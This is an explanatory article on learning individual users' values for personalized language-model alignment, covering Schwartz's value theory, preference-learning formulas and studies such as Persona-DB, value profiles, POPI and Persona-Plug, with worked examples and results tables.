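# Learning individual users' values for interpretable alignment of language models

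## What it means to learn one person's values

Personalized alignment means adapting a language model's behaviour to one user instead of to an average of all users. Developers usually train a general-purpose chatbot using the judgments of many people, and everyone then talks to much the same model. Some researchers in personalized alignment go further than adapting individual answers and try to infer what a person cares about in general, using past conversations, choices between answers or replies to questions, so that the model can respond well to requests that person has never made.

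Suppose two people send a chatbot the same message. Each has spent four years on a novel that eleven literary agents have rejected, and each asks whether to keep trying. Answer A is candid: the opening is slow, the rejections probably reflect the quality of the manuscript, and a new book may be a better use of the next four years. Answer B offers comfort by emphasizing how few people finish a novel and how common rejection is, and it suggests trying more agents. Both answers can be truthful. User 1 wants a candid assessment, even if it hurts, because he has to decide what to do with his time. User 2 already knows the odds but lacks the courage to go on, so she would find A correct but useless.

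### Preferences, values, traits and labels

A preference is a choice or ranking among particular options, as when user 1 picks A over B. A value is a broad priority, such as honesty or security, that helps to explain many of a person's preferences. According to the book chapter *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists take values to be abstract motivational goals that apply across situations. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, in sport and in politics, with friends and with strangers.

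Learning a user's values is useful because values can help predict what he will want in other situations. If a user picked response A over response B because he values honesty, a system can guess that he will also want straight answers about his tax return and his cough. But he may have picked A because B was wordy, in which case that guess has no basis and he may want comfort about the cough. The system can't tell which reason he had from this choice alone.

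Schwartz considers it "hazardous" to infer value priorities from survey answers about specific attitudes, since several values may lie behind any one answer. A respondent who names free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Researchers who infer values this way, he argues, would have to ask many such questions across many areas of life and then look for consistencies that may not exist. He recommends a short questionnaire about the basic values themselves instead. Inferring values from a chat history is difficult for the same reason, and the user has picked the topics and may have covered only two or three. Asking people directly only partly solves the problem. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, holds that values rarely influence everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware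 of them when two values important to them conflict. If so, the choices worth collecting are those in which the person has to give something up.

Personality also differs from values. A trait such as timidity describes how someone tends to feel and act, whether or not he approves of it. A timid man may value courage more than most things, and a model that adapted to his timidity would soften answers he wants to be blunt.

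Demographic labels describe groups and may not capture one person's values. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) illustrates personalization with the question of what happens after death. Its "Christian believer" gets scripture, and its "non-religious person" gets the biology of brain and organ failure, but plenty of believers might ask that question wanting the biology. Schwartz traces value priorities to inborn temperament, to experiences that people share with others of their age, education or occupation, and to experiences of their own, such as emigration or relations with their parents. Of these, a demographic label is at best a clue to the shared experiences.

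Alignment research has often skipped these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. They added the question about definitions only after a first reading showed how few papers offered one. Their sample somewhat favors this result, because they drew it from highly cited papers that build on four classic papers on training from human feedback, and such work can be expected to rely on preferences.

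### Two vocabularies for values

Writing down a person's values requires words for them. Schwartz's theory of basic values names ten values and distinguishes them by the goal each serves.

| Value | Central goal | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness |
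| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
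| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |

Schwartz's ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values are based on similar motives and opposite ones conflict, so seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others. Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 nations, but people rank the values differently. In his view, the trade-offs among the ranked values guide action. For example, going to church may promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

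To measure the ranking, Schwartz and his colleagues developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who values creativity, and mark on a six-point scale how much like them each person is. The 21-item version takes five or six minutes. Some people rate nearly everything highly, so researchers correct for each respondent's average rating before comparing individuals. The scores are still a fairly rough measure of one person. When Israeli students completed both this questionnaire and Schwartz's older one, their two scores for the same value correlated at 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power, 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity. If a researcher treats such scores as the truth when testing a language model's guesses, the test results will be uncertain too.

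The ten values also don't settle what the two novelists want. Schwartz lists "honest" under benevolence, beside "helpful", "loyal" and "forgiving", so a person who ranks benevolence high could reasonably ask for either answer. A useful description of user 1 would have to be more specific, such as "wants an honest assessment of his work even when it hurts".

The World Values Survey provides the other common vocabulary. Since 1981 its researchers have interviewed representative national samples in almost 120 societies, using a standardized questionnaire on subjects such as democracy, religion, foreigners, gender equality, work and family. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and is due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. By Schwartz's standard, many of the questions concern attitudes rather than values, because they name a particular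 subject. The survey is still useful for work on language models because each respondent answers many questions, so a researcher can hide some of a person's answers and test whether a model predicts them from the rest. The IndieValueCatalog dataset, from *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), rewrites 253 of the survey's questions as 929 plain statements and covers 93,279 respondents from more than 70 countries.

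### How choices train a model

The standard method for training chatbots on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much people will like it. They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from the model it started as.

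The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores with choices:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a person picks A, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.50, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

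This relies on an assumption about people that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as noisy rationality. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(kU), where U is the option's expected utility and k measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. With two options, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, with k times the difference in utility in place of the difference in score. A two-point lead in score can therefore mean a strong preference that the person follows inconsistently or a mild one that they follow consistently, and an observer cannot tell which from the choices alone.

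Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the algebra. Given a reward r, the best model under the RLHF objective assigns each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Turned around, the same relation lets one read a reward off the language model itself:

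r(A) − r(B) = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

In this expression, π(A) is the probability that the trained model gives answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability before this training. Developers who use DPO put the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model until the formula best fits the recorded choices. In their standard forms, both methods assume that one set of scores applies to everyone.

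### Two users and one set of scores

Suppose user 1 scores answer A two points above answer B, and user 2 scores B two points above A. User 1 then picks A with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and user 2 with probability σ(−2) = 0.12. If they make equally many comparisons and nobody records who made which, A wins (0.88 + 0.12)/2 = 0.50 of the time in the pooled data, the same as if both users had no preference and chose at random. Only a score difference of zero yields 0.50, so a shared reward model learns no difference between the answers, which is wrong for both users. The language model then keeps whatever leaning it already had between A and B.

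Collecting more anonymous comparisons does not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry users, and that anonymous data are not enough to determine even the average of the users' scores. Suppose three quarters of the population are like user 1. The average lead of A is then 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point, but A wins 69 per cent of comparisons, and a shared model fitted to that figure gives a lead of only 0.80. Pooling can also favour bland responses. In another of their examples, one third of users strongly favour long summaries, one third strongly favour short ones and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. DPO favours the medium length, although long and short summaries both have a higher average score.

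Labelling each comparison with the user who made it makes it much easier to learn what each person values. If the two types of user are equally common, a single choice of A makes it 88 per cent likely that the person resembles user 1, and a second such choice raises that to 98 per cent. But users of real systems don't fall into two known types, and their requests keep changing. Even someone who knew user 1's scores perfectly would predict his choice correctly only 88 per cent of the time, because he picks B the other 12 per cent.

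### A reward for each user

The formal remedy is to add the user to the reward model's inputs. Instead of r(x, y), the score of answer y to request x, the model computes r(x, y, u), the score of that answer for user u. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as a set of models, one per user, each of which maximizes the expected value of r(x, y, u) over the requests it receives. In practice, these are often a single model given different information about each user. For the novelists, r(x, A, 1) − r(x, B, 1) = 2 and r(x, A, 2) − r(x, B, 2) = −2, and their opposite preferences no longer cancel.

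The definition does not specify values, so u could be represented by a demographic label, a user embedding (a list of numbers that represents one user inside a model and is not readable by itself) or a value profile (a readable description of one person's values, in words or as scores on named values). As Xie and colleagues point out, one person's interactions are frequently too few for a model to learn much from, and many methods therefore borrow from similar users. The argument for using values is that a short statement of a person's priorities might let a model infer more from the same few choices, provided that the statement is right.

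Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any reward function captures even one person's values. Some values are hard to measure on a common scale, and people construct their preferences from reasons that change with the context. For example, user 2 may want answer A next month, when a publisher's deadline is close. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with the norms of a good assistant instead of its user's preferences. Their objection counts against treating r(x, y, u) as a fixed fact about a person. They allow that it has less force for a narrow task in which people are willing to weigh one value against another, and choosing the tone of feedback on a manuscript is arguably such a task. Guan and colleagues take an intermediate position: the assistant follows personal preferences within limits set by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On that view, user 2 may have her comforting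 answer as long as it is honest about the book.

### From evidence to correction

A system has to collect evidence about the user, draw inferences from it, store them, act on them and correct them. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a closed loop, because every answer affects the evidence that comes next. The loop can entrench a mistake. Once a system has classed user 2 as someone who wants comfort, it will give her comforting answers, and her polite thanks will look like confirmation.

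Evidence of a user's values may be a plain instruction ("be blunt with me") or a pattern in what the user chooses, edits and ignores. Instructions are informative but rare, so most of the available evidence is patterns, which Guan and colleagues warn are noisy and inconsistent. A system can use explicit inference, writing down what the user is thought to value as a separate step before answering, or implicit inference, adapting to the user's data without stating any conclusion. Persona-DB (2024) stores descriptions of the user in words, while Persona-Plug (2024) condenses the user's history into an embedding. Either record can then steer the answer, for example as extra input to the language model.

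How a system records a user's values matters most to the user when he needs to correct the record. If user 1's profile wrongly says "prefers encouragement to criticism", he can read that sentence and delete it. If the profile is an embedding, he can only keep choosing candid answers and wait for the embedding to change. This is why explicit inference is said to make alignment easier to inspect and correct, but that is true only if the deleted sentence was actually affecting the model's answers.

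## Inferring a written profile from a person's history

The simplest way to personalize a chatbot is to paste the user's history into the prompt, the text given to the model before it answers. Histories can run to hundreds of posts or messages, and most are irrelevant to the current request. Developers therefore often use retrieval, in which a search program picks out the past items most relevant to the request and adds only those to the prompt. Retrieval doesn't help if the user has never written anything relevant. For example, if a woman has posted often about her city's libraries and buses but never about railways, a system trying to predict her view of a rail strike will find no posts on the subject.

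A written profile might fill the gap. From her posts about libraries and buses, a language model could infer that she cares about public services in general, which would be relevant to the railways too. *Persona-DB* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) builds a system on this idea and tests whether it helps a model predict people's reactions to the news.

### The four layers of Persona-DB

Persona-DB holds four layers of data about each user. The bottom layer is the raw history, and a language model writes each higher layer from the layers below it. Sun and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write these layers and make the final predictions. The table shows the process for an invented user, Ruth.

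| Layer | Contents | Ruth's entries |
|---|---|---|
| History | Her posts, word for word | "Closing the Elm Street library is a disgrace"; "Three buses cancelled this morning"; "The night nurses were angels" |
| Distilled persona | Facts and opinions close to the posts | Library closures: opposed. City council: distrusts it. Nurses: admires them |
| Induced persona | More abstract beliefs | Public services: the state should fund them properly |
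| Cache | Fixed categories, the same for every user | Universalism, benevolence, security |

For the distilled persona, the model fills in a form with thirteen headings, including the user's profession, social roles, possessions, emotional patterns and view of each issue that interests her. In a second prompt, Sun and colleagues ask for more abstract beliefs, not yet in the form, that could predict her views on other subjects. The cache uses categories that people defined in advance, so that a program can compare users. Some of the form's headings suit this purpose because the model has to choose from a fixed list. For example, it chooses Ruth's values from Schwartz's ten and her moral concerns from ten terms such as care, fairness and loyalty.

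The induced persona involves the most guesswork, and Sun and colleagues describe its contents as conjectures. Schwartz's warning about inferring values from specific attitudes applies here. For example, Ruth may object to the library's closure only because her grandson does his homework there. She would also struggle to find out what a conclusion about her values was based on, because Sun and colleagues instruct the model to give her values and abstract beliefs without justifying them.

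To check quality, three graduate students rated 50 of the model's extractions from users' histories, with an average score of 3.9 out of 5. They could judge whether an extraction fitted the user's posts, but they would have needed to ask the user whether it was true.

### Borrowing from similar users

Even an abstract belief may not bear on every question, and many users post very little. Sun and colleagues therefore added a step called the join, which lets the system use other people's data. A program converts the text of each user's cache into an embedding that reflects its meaning, and measures how closely two users' embeddings match. It uses cosine similarity:

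similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator corrects for their size. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The program then pools the databases of the users most similar to Ruth.

When a headline arrives, the search draws on both Ruth's database and the pooled one in a fixed proportion. In the main tests, the model received 40 items, ten of them from other users. Suppose the headline announces a three-day rail strike. Ruth has never mentioned railways, but several people with the same listed values have supported earlier strikes, so the model predicts that she will react positively. That may be right, but if she takes the train to hospital appointments, she may oppose the strike, and the system will have attributed other people's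 opinion to her.

Sun and colleagues give two real cases in which borrowing worked. In the first, the headline reported that the sprinter Justin Gatlin had beaten Usain Bolt. The user's own posts were mostly about the environment, travel and technology, and a model using these predicted a neutral reply. With the borrowed items, which included good wishes to a Nigerian football team, the model correctly predicted a positive reply. In the second, the headline quoted the president of Planned Parenthood at a women's march. The user had written about politics but not about racial equality, and borrowed statements supporting minority rights changed the prediction from neutral to positive, which was also correct. In both cases, the correct prediction relied on views the user had not expressed.

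The prompt does label the neighbours' items separately, with a note that they may not help and that the model should treat them cautiously. Someone reading the prompt could therefore tell Ruth's opinions from her neighbours', although the prediction combines them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that personas can stereotype people, and they call for privacy protections and consent before a system combines users' data.

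### What the news test showed

The main test used replies that Twitter users had posted to news headlines. The model had to predict whether each of 1,039 replies was positive, negative or neutral, and how intense it was on a scale from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues scored the intensity predictions by rank correlation, which measures how well the predicted order of the replies matches the actual order. On their scale, 100 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

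| Information about the user | Rank correlation | Correct sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 most relevant posts | 40.96 | 58.52 |
| Full history, as far as it fitted | 42.80 | 59.58 |
| Summary written for the task | 44.89 | 59.96 |
| Persona-DB | 47.67 | 62.66 |
| Persona-DB without the join | 44.66 | 61.79 |
| Persona-DB without the induced persona | 43.21 | 60.73 |

Persona-DB did better with 40 items than the same model did with the full history. However, its lead over an ordinary summary on rank correlation came entirely from borrowing other users' data. Without that step, it scored 44.66, slightly below the summary's 44.89. It still led by 1.83 points in predicting sentiment, but that is about 19 of the 1,039 replies.

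Removing the induced persona reduced performance more than removing the join did. One plausible explanation is that the two work together. A neighbour's general belief about public services might also apply to Ruth, but little can be inferred about her from a neighbour's post about a particular bus route.

Borrowing helped users with short histories. Among the 100 users with the least data, who averaged about 14 interactions, Persona-DB predicted the sentiment correctly 77.67 per cent of the time, against 73.79 per cent without the join and 69.90 per cent for the summary. The group is small, so the lead over the summary amounts to about eight replies. Borrowing also helped the 300 users with the longest histories, for whom Persona-DB without the join did worse than the summary on rank correlation (41.41 against 44.65). When Sun and colleagues cut the number of items from 40 to ten, the advantage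 over the summary almost disappeared.

These results are about predicting what people would say, which is a different task from giving them better answers. Ruth might reply angrily to a headline about library closures and still want a calm, balanced explanation when she asks a chatbot how councils set their budgets. Accurately predicting her anger could even make the answer worse if it led the chatbot to write angrily too.

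### Measuring what a profile preserves

Persona-DB's profile is one of several inputs, so its scores don't show how much a written description can convey by itself. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested the description alone in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, using two language models. The encoder reads one person's ratings, such as judgments of whether online comments are toxic, and lists values or beliefs that might explain them. The decoder reads the list, but not the ratings, and predicts how the same person rated other items.

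Sorensen and colleagues trained the decoder but not the encoder. They instructed the encoder to list general beliefs rather than ones specific to the questions, and allowed it to speculate as long as the list was exhaustive. They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on profiles of the other half.

To compare a profile with the ratings behind it, they needed a common measure. They used the decoder's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rating the person actually chose, averaged over many ratings. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A decoder that gives the right rating a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it a quarter has a loss of 2 bits. The usable information in a description of a person is the amount by which it reduces the loss:

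information = loss without user data − loss with the description

Suppose the loss is 1.50 bits when the decoder has no information about the person, 1.30 bits when it is given examples of her past ratings and 1.35 bits when it is given her profile instead. The examples provide 1.50 − 1.30 = 0.20 bits, and the profile provides 1.50 − 1.35 = 0.15 bits, so the profile preserves 0.15/0.20, or 75 per cent, of the usable information. Judging the profile requires both this figure and the share of the original uncertainty about her ratings that it removes, which is only 0.15/1.50, or 10 per cent.

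In the experiments, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70 per cent of the usable information on each of the four larger datasets.

| Dataset | What it records | Accuracy with no user data (%) | With profile (%) | With examples (%) | Information preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Americans' opinions | 52.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 74 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Toxicity of comments | 70.5 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 76 |
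| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 71.8 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 71 |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | 59.2 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 94 |

The highest figure, for ValuePrism, is weak evidence about real users because the dataset's "raters" are single values, rights or duties, each of which Sorensen and colleagues treated as a person. An encoder can easily name a value from judgments based on it alone. On the three datasets with human raters, the profiles reduced the loss by only 10 to 12 per cent. People's ratings remained hard to predict even when the model was given the examples, so most of the remaining error did not come from the profiles.

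Of the six datasets in the study, PRISM is the closest to personalized alignment, because it records which of several chatbot answers people preferred. It is also one of the two small datasets, and its results are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Accuracy was 56.6 per cent with no user data, 58.0 with examples and 60.4 with profiles, each with a margin of around two points. The share of the examples' usable information that the profiles preserved was calculated as 220 per cent, but this figure is meaningless because the examples provided almost no usable information.

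Encoder quality matters a great deal. On DICES, profiles from two smaller Gemma models made predictions worse than using no profile at all. A system that describes a user badly may therefore serve them worse than one that doesn't personalize.

### Profiles, demographics and groups

Sorensen and colleagues also gave the decoder demographic details in place of a profile. On the two toxicity datasets, a full set of details such as age, gender, race and education barely improved its predictions, while the profiles helped. On OpinionQA, however, where the demographic details include party and political ideology, the decoder was slightly more accurate with them than with the profiles (61.0 per cent against 60.3). Giving it both raised accuracy to 62.4 per cent, about the same as with up to 32 past answers. The OpinionQA result weakens the case for values less than it seems to, because political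 ideology is arguably closer to a value than to a demographic label.

If many people share much the same values, a system may not need to write a separate profile for each of them. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles at random and searched for the two, four or eight that together best predicted everyone's ratings. Each person was assigned whichever of these profiles fitted her best. On DICES, eight shared profiles preserved 93 per cent of the usable information, compared with 71 per cent for individual profiles. On OpinionQA, the figures were 77 and 74 per cent.

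A profile written for somebody else can predict a person's ratings better than their own profile, probably because of how the profiles are selected. The encoder writes an individual profile in one attempt and nobody checks it against the person's ratings, whereas the program picks a shared profile because it predicts those ratings well. A system could improve individual profiles by writing several for each person and keeping the one that best predicts their ratings.

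Shared profiles worked much less well on Hatespeech-Kumar, where eight of them preserved 46 per cent of the information, compared with 76 per cent for individual profiles. Some disagreements follow a few broad lines, such as how much offensive language a person will tolerate, while others are more specific to the individual. Where a few groups are enough, sorting people into them also means the system never has to write anything personal about anyone. The groups on OpinionQA largely matched political ideology, but those on DICES cut across every demographic category, so a developer who relied on demographics would have missed them.

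### Calibration and altered profiles

Sorensen and colleagues also found that their decoder was well calibrated, meaning that when it gives a rating a probability of 70 per cent, people choose that rating about 70 per cent of the time. A chatbot could use such probabilities to decide when to ask the user instead of assuming. Decoders that weren't trained on the dataset in question gave less reliable probabilities. Calibration also applies only to the predicted ratings. The profile doesn't indicate how certain its statements are, so a reader of "believes in personal responsibility" can't tell whether the encoder based it on strong evidence or on speculation, which its instructions allowed.

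If users are to correct their profiles, a change in the text has to change the predictions in a sensible way. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues ran the decoder on each item with 100 different profiles and kept the two that produced the most different predictions. They then asked a Gemini model to match the two profiles to the two sets of predictions. In one case the question was whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. With a profile that put the collective good ahead of individual needs, the decoder gave "immoral" a probability of 94 per cent. With a profile that expressed a strong belief in individual liberty, it gave "moral" 92 per cent, as most readers would expect.

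Gemini's accuracy ranged from 80.0 per cent on PRISM to 96.3 per cent on Hatespeech-Kumar, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the decoder generally responded to profiles as their wording would suggest. The test was easy, though, because it used only the most contrasting pairs, and a language model, rather than people, judged the results. A user who corrects her profile will usually change a line or two, and whether such small edits have the intended effect is part of the wider problem of faithfulness.

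### Training the summarizer

Both systems so far use a language model that was not trained to write profiles. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model that writes the profile, the summarizer, by rewarding it for summaries that help a second model, the generator, favour the answers a user prefers.

The training works on the direct preference optimization formula from the previous section, with one addition: the generator now also reads a summary z of the user. For a request x, a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is

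loss = −log σ( β log[π(A | x, z)/π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x, z)/π₀(B | x)] )

As before, π₀ is the original model, which reads no summary. The loss is low when the summary makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

User 1, the novelist, preferred the candid answer A to the comforting answer B. Suppose β is 0.1 and the summary "wants frank criticism of his work" raises the log-probability of A by 12 and lowers that of B by 8. The difference is 20, and multiplying by β gives 2. The formula then assigns his actual choice a probability of σ(2) = 0.88, and the loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. The vaguer summary "likes clear, helpful answers" may also be true of him, but suppose it raises both log-probabilities by 5. The difference is then zero, so the formula assigns his choice a probability of 0.50, no better than chance, and the loss is 0.69.

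During training, the summarizer reads a few signals about a user, such as four earlier choices between answers, and writes eight candidate summaries. A program scores each summary by its loss on another of the user's choices, then adjusts the summarizer to make the better-scoring ones more likely. A penalty limits how far the summarizer drifts from its original way of writing. The generator stays fixed during this stage, but developers can train it afterwards to use the summaries better.

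Chen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which a persona defines each test user. ELIX contains explanations for readers at five levels of education, Review contains reviews that differ in tone and length, and Roleplay contains conversations with detailed invented characters. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the persona and chose between a personalized answer and an ordinary answer from the same model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the personalized answer won before the generator was trained.

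| Text added to the prompt | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw user data | 49.3 | 53.5 | 35.3 |
| Summary from the untrained summarizer | 47.4 | 57.7 | 39.4 |
| Summary from POPI | 63.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 |

Answers based on the raw data or on untrained summaries lost to the ordinary answer on Roleplay and did about as well as it on ELIX. Training made the summaries useful and much shorter. On ELIX they averaged about 53 tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with about 536 before training and 3,175 for the raw data. When Chen and colleagues told the untrained summarizer to keep its summaries short, answers based on them won only 47.5 per cent of the time, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. Training the generator as well raised the results to 64.0, 88.1 and 70.1 per cent.

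Chen and colleagues also tested the summaries with eight models that had not been used in training, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini. The personalized answers won 70.8 per cent of comparisons on ELIX and 79.9 per cent on Review. On Roleplay they won only 52.6 per cent on average, and 37.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A user could in principle take such a short text from one chatbot to another, which would be much harder with a user embedding that only one model can use.

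However, training a summary to be useful does not guarantee that it describes the user. On ELIX, the trained summaries contain phrases such as "child-centric language and simple definitions", which describe the kind of answer a person prefers rather than her values. One Roleplay summary did not describe the user at all. The user was a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cared about sustainability and local businesses, but the summary was a first-person statement that the assistant could answer questions on health, technology, travel and other topics. Chen and colleagues explain that when the reward gives little guidance, the penalty for drifting pushes the summarizer back towards behaving like a chatbot.

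They also tried alternating between training the summarizer and training the generator, so that the two adapted to each other. The summaries grew to about 2,048 tokens, from 223 in the normal procedure, and became useful mainly to the generator they were trained with. Answers based on them won 54.6 per cent of comparisons with that generator, but only 17.0 per cent with an untrained one. Keeping the generator fixed in the first stage prevents this, which is a good reason to accept the restriction if people and other models need to use the profiles.

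### What a summary leaves out

Using summaries reduces accuracy somewhat, even when the summarizer is trained. Chen and colleagues also used AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, to measure how often each method shifted the generator towards the answer the user preferred, where chance is 50 per cent. With a trained generator and a mixture of user data, POPI reached 71.1 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent for a generator trained on the raw data. When the data included only the user's own writing, the figures were 54.5 and 57.4 per cent, so even the complete text of a person's posts was little help in predicting which answer they would prefer. Chen and colleagues suspect that the summarizer discards details that a trained generator could use but the fixed one cannot.

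A summary also loses detail about how consistent a preference is and when it applies. A line such as "prefers candid feedback" doesn't show whether the person chose candour nineteen times out of twenty or eleven, or whether all the choices concerned her writing and none her health. Past choices contain that information, and a summarizer has to decide how much of it to keep. An encoder told to write general beliefs will tend to drop the exceptions, although the next request may depend on one. User 2 wants comfort about her novel now, but a profile that reads "values encouragement" leaves out the month when her deadline changes that.

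People also have habits that are hard to put into words. Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the wording of the reasons people gave for their opinions in one of their datasets. Examples of a person's earlier writing helped, but profiles did not help significantly. The dataset is small, and the decoder may have needed more training. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that some people begin every justification with the same phrase and that some write much more than others. A list of values omits such habits, which are immediately apparent from the examples. A user embedding can also capture them without describing them.

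## Inferring a numerical representation of a person

A user embedding is a set of numbers that a program computes from a person's history or choices, and that a language model learns to use when it answers. Training determines how the numbers affect the model's answers, so no developer decides what any of them stands for.

### Persona-Plug

Training a separate copy of a model for every user is expensive, and retrieval gives the model only the few items from the user's history that are closest to the request. *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to use the whole history without changing the language model's parameters.

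Take an invented user, Tom, who has reviewed a kettle, a toaster and a novel. He has just written a review of a coffee machine, and the system has to predict how many stars he gave it. A small encoder turns each past review into an embedding h, and a second encoder turns the current request into an embedding x. To judge how relevant past item i is, the program takes the dot product x · hᵢ, which is cosine similarity without the correction for size. It then converts the dot products into weights that add up to 1:

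wᵢ = e^(x · hᵢ) / Σₖ e^(x · hₖ)

If the dot products are 2 for the kettle, 1 for the toaster and 0 for the novel, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A retrieval program that picked one item would use the kettle and ignore the rest, but here even the novel has some influence. The weighted items add up to a single vector:

P = Σᵢ wᵢ Proj(hᵢ)

Proj is a small network that translates the encoder's embeddings into the format the language model uses for words. The program places P in front of the request, where it takes the space of one extra word. An instruction embedding, I, comes before P. It is the same for every user and helps the model with the task in general.

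The training data contain what each person actually wrote, such as the headline a journalist gave an article. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of that text, the loss is

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | I, P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all tokens and all users. The loss is low when the model, given P, assigns a high probability to the person's own words. Training adjusts only I, the request encoder and Proj. A new user needs no training of his own. He supplies past examples of the same kind of task, and the existing encoders compute his vector.

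Because the weights depend on the request, Tom has one vector for the coffee machine and another for a detective story. *ComMer* (2025) criticizes this design because the system cannot compute the vector in advance, and argues that such a small embedding has limited capacity. The weights offer a little transparency, since a developer can see that the kettle review counted for 67 per cent, but they don't show what information the model used from it.

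### What Persona-Plug's results measure

In the published version of the paper, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report results on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark for personalization. Their main language model was FlanT5-XXL, from 2022, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. "Word overlap" in the table is ROUGE-1, which compares the words in the output with those the person used.

| Task | Measure | No user data | Best retrieval method | Persona-Plug |
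|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying citations | Accuracy | 0.502 | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| Tagging films | Accuracy | 0.359 | 0.430 | 0.559 |
| Predicting star ratings | Average error (lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| Writing news headlines | Word overlap | 0.176 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| Writing scholarly titles | Word overlap | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.487 |
| Paraphrasing tweets | Word overlap | 0.449 | 0.461 | 0.537 |

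The gains are large for film tags and tweets and tiny for scholarly titles. When Liu and colleagues built the vector from only the four most relevant items, film-tag accuracy on a separate validation set fell from 0.565 to 0.492, which supports their case for using the whole history. Results on the other tasks changed much less. Adding one retrieved item to the prompt as plain text improved results on every task except film tagging, so the vector had evidently lost some useful detail.

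All six tasks score a system on how well it reproduces what a person did before. A vector that predicts Tom's film tags may capture only his labelling habits and none of his values. The tasks also don't test whether anyone preferred the personalized answers.

Newer comparisons are less favourable to Persona-Plug. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) reports word overlap for Llama-3.1-8B with a single example per user. Persona-Plug scored 0.295, above the 0.251 from putting the example in the prompt but below the 0.345 from LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters.

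### Updating on a person's choices

A choice between two answers is more direct evidence of what someone wants from a chatbot than a film tag is. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to learn from it when the possible types of user are known. Suppose everyone is either like user 1, the novelist who wants candour, or like user 2, who wants comfort. The rule is

new odds of type 1 = old odds × P(choice | type 1) / P(choice | type 2)

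A type 1 user chooses the candid answer A with probability 0.88 and a type 2 user with probability 0.12, a ratio of e², or 7.39. Starting from even odds, one choice of A therefore makes the odds 7.39 to 1 in favor of type 1, and a second makes them 54.6 to 1. These odds correspond to the probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98 mentioned earlier. A choice of the comforting answer B divides the odds by 7.39, so one A and one B return them to even.

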